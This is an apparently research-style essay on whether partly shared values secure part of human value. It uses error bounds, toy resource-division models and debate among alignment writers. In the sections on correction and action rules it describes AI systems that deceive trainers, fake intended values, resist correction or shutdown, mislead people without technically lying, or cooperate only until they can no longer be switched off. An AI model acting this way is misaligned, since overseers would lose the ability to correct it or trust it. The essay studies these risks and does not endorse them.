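f(x_g) ≥ g(x_g) − ε, because f and g differ by at most ε at x_g.

g(x_g) ≥ g(x_f), because x_g is the AI's best state.

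g(x_f) ≥ f(x_f) − ε, because f and g differ by at most ε at x_f.

Together these give f(x_g) ≥ f(x_f) − 2ε, so people lose at most 2ε however hard the AI optimises and however many states there are. If the AI gets only within t of its own maximum, they lose at most 2ε + t.

In the railway example, an AI whose values were within 0.2 of the human values in every state would choose a state worth at least 0.5 to people. It might turn one train unnecessarily, but it would not crash the trains. The AI in the table differs from the human values by 1 in the crash state.

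The same argument applies to rewards collected over time, but for the bound to be useful, ε has to be small compared with what the agent can gain or lose. In the environment of Marklund and colleagues, with a prize of 100, the faulty proxy is wrong by only 6 in one state and correct in the other two. The bound then allows a loss of 12 per step, but the best and worst policies differ by less than 2 per step, so it rules out no policy.

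The main difficulty is verifying that the bound holds everywhere. Random samples cannot establish this, because a spike may lie between them. Samples are enough if one knows how fast the error can change between states, but the number needed grows exponentially with dimension. A grid with ten points along each dimension has ten billion points in ten dimensions.

Verification is hard even if both functions are neural networks that anyone can inspect. Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues (2021), in *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks*, studied networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. They proved that deciding whether two such networks ever differ by ε or more is NP-complete. A proposed example of such a difference is easy to check, but nobody knows an efficient method that always finds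 one if it exists. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) proves the same for deciding whether two networks ever rank different outputs first.

These results concern the hardest cases, and particular networks may be easier. Teuber and colleagues mention an earlier method that worked well on small examples, such as a pair of networks with 84 ReLU units in total, but reward models for language models can have billions of parameters.

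There is no network to inspect for human values, so someone has to judge each state, including states unlike anything people have experienced. Errors in those judgments add to ε.

The proof uses the bound at only two states, the one the AI chooses and the one that is best for people. Checking the state the AI plans to bring about could therefore reveal a spike that millions of random checks would miss. This would work only if people learned of the plan before the AI carried it out and could judge its results correctly.

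## Whether partly shared values secure part of the value

An AI that shares some human values might bring about part of what people want, or almost none of it. The best-known argument for "almost none" is Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Value is Fragile* (2009), which holds that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human values reliably and in detail.

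### What the fragility claim covers

Yudkowsky describes minds that have nearly all human values but lack one. A mind without boredom would find the best possible experience and replay it forever. A mind that valued feelings but not what they are about would give itself the feeling of having helped a friend without helping anyone. A mind that valued everything except conscious experience might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, though he isn't sure such a mind is possible. He thinks losing any one of several values would destroy nearly all the worth of the future, but he doesn't think this is true of every value.

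Yudkowsky argues that most optimisers would not develop human-like boredom, even though exploring is useful. He thinks they would explore only as long as it helped and then repeat the best thing they had found. Human boredom involves wanting novelty for its own sake, which he regards as an accident of evolution.

In all these examples, one value is missing completely, and the others are worth little without it. That would not happen if human value were a weighted sum. If novelty contributed 5% of the total, an AI that ignored it would reduce the total by at most 5%. The claim therefore requires values to combine more like a product, where a single zero makes the total zero. The essay does not discuss an AI that has every human value but weighs some of them slightly wrong.

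In *But exactly how complex and fragile?*, Katja Grace doubts that even the slightest distance from true human values means losing everything. She returned to the subject in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (AI Impacts, 2022), where she argues that leaving boredom out of a list of human values is like leaving out the nose when drawing a face from memory. People who write down such lists make that kind of mistake, but a system that learns from many examples rarely does, and face generators almost never produce a face without a nose. She asks what a slight but catastrophic difference would look like, and whether the AI would have a slightly different concept of justice or value satisfaction a little more relative to joy.

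A small model shows how much omitting a value differs from underweighting it. Suppose ten concerns share one resource, and human value is the product of the amounts they receive, each raised to the power 0.1. An AI maximises a similar product, but with too small a power for one concern. It divides the resource in proportion to the powers in its own product.

| The AI's power for one concern, compared with the correct one | Human value lost |
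|---|---|
| Half | 2% |
| A tenth | 13% |
| A hundredth | 30% |
| Zero | 100% |

So value can be fragile in Yudkowsky's sense and still survive large errors of weight. Weighted sums are forgiving too. If each concern ranges from 0 to 1, the loss is at most the sum of all the changes in the weights. Moving 0.01 of weight from joy to satisfaction changes two weights by 0.01 each, so it costs at most 0.02. (In the earlier example with 10,000 decisions, each change was tiny but together they came to about 91% of the total weight.)

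Grace's other example, the slightly different concept of justice, is harder to dismiss because two concepts can agree about every familiar case and disagree about an unfamiliar one, which an optimiser may then seek out. Yudkowsky now puts the problem this way. Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, quotes him as saying that current technology is too poor to produce a near miss like an AI that cares about everything except music and freedom. Yudkowsky expects parts of the AI's values to be roughly right on the training data, but to reach their maximum far from what people hoped for.

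The comparison with faces does not settle this, because a face generator produces typical faces and doesn't search for the most face-like image. A commenter on Grace's essay proposed checking which image a classifier scores highest as a cat, and found a source reporting that such searches tend to produce noise. Carlsmith notes that asking an image model for the most cat-like image gives reasonable pictures, and that it is unclear which of the two tests is right.

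### How close is close enough

Grace also questions comparing an AI's values to a single set of human values, since people's values differ. If an AI's values fell within the human range, a future shaped by them would be no worse for you, on average, than one shaped by another person. Even a single person might reach different values after long reflection, depending on how the reflection went.

This argument requires the AI's error to be about as small as the differences between people. Grace says it might be larger, because the training examples are limited and because training might produce an AI that only pretends to have the intended values. Such an AI's real values could be almost anything, so the argument would not apply.

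Carlsmith uses the differences between people to test the fragility claim. The usual theoretical argument for the claim is that two similar value functions may agree over the options people normally consider but disagree over the far larger set open to a superintelligence, an AI much more capable than any person. Nothing in that argument is specific to AIs, so if it holds, people should also fear a future optimised for their neighbour's values. Carlsmith treats this as a reason either to doubt the argument or to extend the worry to humans, though he adds that AIs are psychologically much further from people than people are from each other. He has not seen anyone work out the argument rigorously.

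### Whose concepts define a small error

In a reply to Grace, John Wentworth objected that nobody has said which distance is supposed to be small. Two descriptions of human values may be close in terms of human concepts but far apart in the concepts an AI uses, or the other way round. He thinks value may well be robust to errors that people would call small, but is certainly fragile to errors that are small by many mathematically simple measures of distance.

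Rohin Shah answered that machine learning is good at learning distances. Trained networks recognise images where simple rules easily fail, and he expected vision models with richer data to acquire roughly the human concept of a tree. Wentworth agreed about trees but not about values, and he wanted a way to verify that the concepts match. He considered a system that nobody can check useless for safety, and compared relying on one to building a record-breaking bridge merely because earlier bridges had stood. Much of their disagreement arises because Shah was predicting what would probably happen, without claiming that anyone could guarantee it, while Wentworth wanted verification. Evidence of typical behaviour can therefore support Shah's prediction without satisfying Wentworth.

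In *Review of 'But exactly how complex and fragile?'*, Alex Turner argues that a distance is not enough either, because fragility is how sensitive the outcome is to a change in some agent's motives, and that also depends on what happens after the change. A maximiser and a quantiliser with the same flawed values can produce very different worlds. Two people who agree on the distance may still disagree about fragility because one imagines a sudden takeover by a maximiser and the other a slow spread of many limited systems.

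Wentworth replied that one can treat these circumstances as constraints on which states of the world are reachable. Near the best state, some changes matter much more than others. For example, suppose human value falls by 50a² + 0.5b² when the world moves a units from that state in one direction and b units in another. An error that moves the world half a unit lowers human value by 12.5 in the first direction and 0.125 in the second. If the constraints allow movement only in the second direction, the error does little harm. Wentworth conceded that this model has many problems, but it shows why the size of an error, expressed as a single number, is a poor guide to the loss.

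### A small error and a small weight

Partial alignment can mean two things. An AI's values may point in nearly the right direction, with small errors spread over many concerns. Or the AI may care about exactly what people care about, but give it only part of the weight:

V = wH + (1 − w)X

Here H is human value, X is some other goal, and w is the weight on human value.

Any reward vector less than 90° from the human one is a positive multiple of it plus a perpendicular remainder, so we can write the AI's values as a mixture of human values and that remainder. The remainder may be many unrelated mistakes or a single goal that the AI would use the whole world to pursue, and the distance D does not distinguish between these two cases.

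Stuart Armstrong's *On the fragility of values* bounds the value lost when an AI pursues a small second goal alongside the intended one. He imagines a utility function U that equals the lowest of a hundred components, such as friendship, love and autonomy. An AI whose utility function omits autonomy may leave it at zero, which makes U zero. But if the AI maximises U + W, where U is complete and W is any function between 0 and 1, it can lose at most one unit of U, because no gain in W could make up for a larger loss. Armstrong concludes that values are fragile while someone is defining them but fairly robust once the definition is complete.

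Maximising the mixture wH + (1 − w)X is the same as maximising H plus (1 − w)/w times X. If H and X both range from 0 to 1, people therefore lose at most (1 − w)/w compared with maximising H alone. This limit is about 0.11 when w = 0.9, but it rises to 1 when w = 0.5, which is already the most people could lose. For smaller weights, what people get depends on the options available.

### Dividing one resource

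Suppose w is 0.1 and the AI controls one unit of a divisible resource, such as energy. It gives a share x to people and the rest to its other goal.

If returns are linear, the value of each share equals its size. The AI gains 0.1 for every unit it gives to people and 0.9 for every unit it gives to the other goal, so it gives people nothing. It would also give them nothing at any other weight on people below 0.5.

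If returns are logarithmic, the AI maximises 0.1 log x + 0.9 log(1 − x). Each further bit of resource is worth less the more a goal already has, and the best division makes the last bit equally valuable on both sides:

0.1/x = 0.9/(1 − x)

The solution is x = 0.1, so people get 10%. The table adds two other kinds of returns and a smaller weight.

| Value of an amount x | People's share, w = 0.1 | People's share, w = 0.01 |
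|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 0 |
| √x | 1.2% | 0.01% |
| log x | 10% | 1% |
| −1/x | 25% | 9% |

Now compare the AI's values with human values. Suppose the comparison covers outcomes in which the amounts for people and for the other goal vary independently, and the two components have the same spread. The cosine is then

0.1/√(0.1² + 0.9²) = 0.11

and D is 0.67, close to the 0.71 for unrelated values. This is the same for every row of the table, so D cannot tell us whether people get nothing or a quarter of the resource.

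Restricting the comparison to the divisions the AI can choose does not help much, because among these, more for people always means less for the other goal. If all divisions are equally likely, D is 1 with linear returns and 0.89 with logarithmic returns. A distance of 0.89 normally suggests strongly opposed preferences, but people still get their 10% in that case.

Only the row with square roots matches the cosine. People get 1.2% of the resource, which is worth √0.012, or 11% of the most they could have. The match is exact because the squares of the two values, √x and √(1 − x), always add up to 1, so the possible outcomes lie on an arc of a circle and the angle determines the result, as it did with the ball in the earlier sections.

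The two goals may also have different returns to resources. Suppose the AI has 100 units instead of one, and still gives human value a weight of 0.1. If its other goal has linear returns and human value has logarithmic ones, people get a ninth of a unit, and would get no more if the total were a million. If the returns are swapped, the other goal gets 9 units and people get the remaining 91, though they would get nothing if the total were less than 9. People can therefore gain more from the rival goal having diminishing returns than from the AI giving human value a large weight.

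### Whether the other goal needs people gone

Keeping people alive takes few resources compared with everything a powerful AI might control. Suppose that keeping them alive and reasonably comfortable takes a millionth of the resources and secures half of all human value. Suppose also that the AI gives weight w to human values and 1 − w to another goal, which has linear returns and only competes for resources. The AI then gains 0.5w by keeping people alive and comfortable and loses (1 − w)/1,000,000, so it does this if w is above about two in a million.

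The other goal might instead conflict with people's existence. If their presence reduces the score on that goal by half of its range, the AI keeps them only if w is above 0.5. Such a conflict could also arise for practical reasons, for instance if people were likely to interfere with the AI's plans.

The small weight also has to be on the right thing. An AI that cared slightly about a distorted version of human welfare might use its millionth of the resources on something that needs fewer resources and that people wouldn't recognise as survival. Carlsmith accepts that extreme optimisation for slightly wrong long-term goals would leave almost nothing of value, but he makes exceptions for goals that put a non-trivial weight on something exactly right and for "nice" values, which include some concern for how things go by other agents' standards. Niceness might also be hard to get right, since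 the AI would need the right idea of what the others want.

What people value also matters. Carlsmith points out that fragility hardly applies to views that are mainly about avoiding something, such as suffering. An AI with quite different goals might cause no suffering.

### Power shared among several agents

Many people expect a balance of power to make the problem less severe. Carlsmith partly shares this intuition but has not found a strong argument for it.

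Sharing power doesn't help in every case. Suppose ten AIs each control a tenth of the resource, with linear returns and a weight of 0.1 on human value. None of them gives people anything. If instead one AI shares human values completely and the other nine not at all, the average weight is still 0.1, but people get 10% of the resource. This requires the nine to respect that AI's share, which they might not do if they could take it.

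Grace observes that the world is already full of agents whose aims differ from broad human values, including corporations and political movements, and that law and social pressure mostly restrain them. A commenter replied that these constraints work largely because no agent is much more powerful than the rest. Even the strongest governments cannot eliminate dissent. An AI more powerful than most other actors combined would not be constrained in this way, even if it gained its power gradually.

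### Whether people can correct errors later

An error in AI's values matters less if people can notice and fix it. Grace suggests comparing how fast AI's influence grows with how fast people correct its values. Suppose AI makes 1% of important decisions now and that share doubles every year, reaching 64% after six years. If people halve the remaining error every year, a sixty-fourth of it is left by then. If each halving takes two years, an eighth is left, and that remaining error could become permanent if AI then resists further correction.

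A commenter on Armstrong's post makes a similar point by comparing giving an AI values to taking down a twelve-digit phone number. Someone who has to memorise the whole number before writing it down will probably make a mistake, but writing each digit as it comes and asking for corrections is reliable. Fragility may therefore come from trying to specify everything in one attempt.

Attempts to correct an AI's values fail if the AI hides the errors. Another commenter on Grace's essay argued that once an AI is deceiving its trainers, training no longer keeps its goals near the intended ones, so they may be completely wrong, and the AI may also obstruct attempts to change them. Another worry is that advanced AI may be the last good opportunity to get values right, so even an improvement on today's world could lock in any remaining errors.

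Steve Byrnes, also replying to Grace, proposed building AIs that respect people's wish to stay in control. Such an AI would ask before doing anything drastic and irreversible. Turner considers this compatible with Yudkowsky's claim, because human values would still steer the future through the AI.

### Rules about actions

Carlsmith distinguishes two kinds of AI. A sovereign, in Yudkowsky's term, is an AI that people would trust to optimise the whole future without further input. A corrigible AI follows instructions and accepts correction even though its values are imperfect. A sovereign's values would have to be almost exactly right, whereas a corrigible AI mainly has to reject certain actions, such as deceiving its operators or resisting shutdown. Carlsmith thinks this leaves more room for error.

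He gives the example of two AIs, one that values honesty and one that values "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs in some other cases. The second AI is safe as long as the two concepts also match in the dangerous situations it actually encounters. Similarly, two honest people may disagree about strange hypothetical cases and both still be trustworthy.

How accurate an AI's concept needs to be depends on how the AI uses it. Recognising an unusual photograph of a cat requires less accuracy than producing the most cat-like image possible. An AI uses a rule against lying as a filter. It discards dishonest options and chooses among the rest on other grounds, rather than searching for the most honest action possible. An AI that did search for the action that best fitted a slightly wrong rule might do something odd, but it would not automatically gain from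 seizing power, as an AI with long-term goals usually would.

In the resource example, people would keep the tenth that belongs to them at any weight w, even zero, if the AI reliably followed a rule against taking it. The AI would not need to value what they do with it.

But such rules have to withstand the AI's other goals. People will want some AIs to pursue long-term results, such as making money over ten years, and these AIs will have reason to look for ways around the rules. If a rule forbids lying, the AI may find a plan that misleads people without technically lying. The goal will override a rule that has too little weight, but too much weight may make the AI too cautious to be useful. One commenter on Carlsmith's essay doubted that current training would instil such rules deeply, and expected a capable AI to find strategies the rules don't cover.

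Carlsmith grants these problems. He argues only that strange motives do not by themselves imply catastrophe, because nobody has shown that a small change to a set of safe rules usually leads to a dangerous grab for power. Nobody has shown the opposite either, and he still considers it extremely dangerous to rely on superintelligent AIs whose motives people do not understand.

### Measuring outcomes instead of preferences

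Returns, rivals, corrections and rules all affect what people get, so one could measure the result directly. A natural measure is the human value of the policy the AI prefers, scaled from 0 for the worst achievable policy to 1 for the best. This score equals 1 minus normalised regret. With w = 0.1, the AI that divides a resource scores 0 with linear returns and 0.11 with square-root returns. With logarithmic returns, the worst outcome is infinitely bad, so the scale needs a minimum permitted share.

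This measure is usually asymmetric, as regret was in the kitchen example. One side can do well from the other's choices while its own choices do little for the other, even though D is the same in both directions.

A similar score applies to two players in a game. Fix player A's strategy, and compare what A gets with the best and worst that B could have given A:

alignment of B with A = (A's payoff − worst) / (best − worst)

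The score is undefined if B's choice makes no difference to A. Its definition doesn't include B's preferences, but they affect the score if we assume that B chooses what is best for itself.

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Suppose A cooperates and B defects. B could have given A 3 but gave 0, so B's alignment with A is 0. A could have held B to 1 but gave B 5, so A's alignment with B is 1. The correlation between the two players' payoffs over the four outcomes is −0.69, so D is 0.92 in both directions.

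Correlation also gives equal weight to outcomes that neither player would choose. In the next game, each cell shows A's payoff and then B's.

| | B plays left | B plays right |
|---|---|---|
| A plays up | 2, 2 | 1, −10 |
| A plays down | −10, 1 | 0, 0 |

A does better by playing up whatever B does, and B does better by playing left whatever A does. So they end up in the top left corner, which is the best outcome for both, and each has an alignment of 1 with the other. Yet the correlation between their payoffs is −0.30, and D is 0.81, which is larger than the distance between unrelated preferences.

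The outcome-based score has the opposite weakness, because it describes how a player behaves in only one situation. An AI that cooperates only because people can still switch it off may score 1 until they no longer can. Predicting that change requires knowing the AI's preferences, and even elicited utilities are only partial evidence of them.
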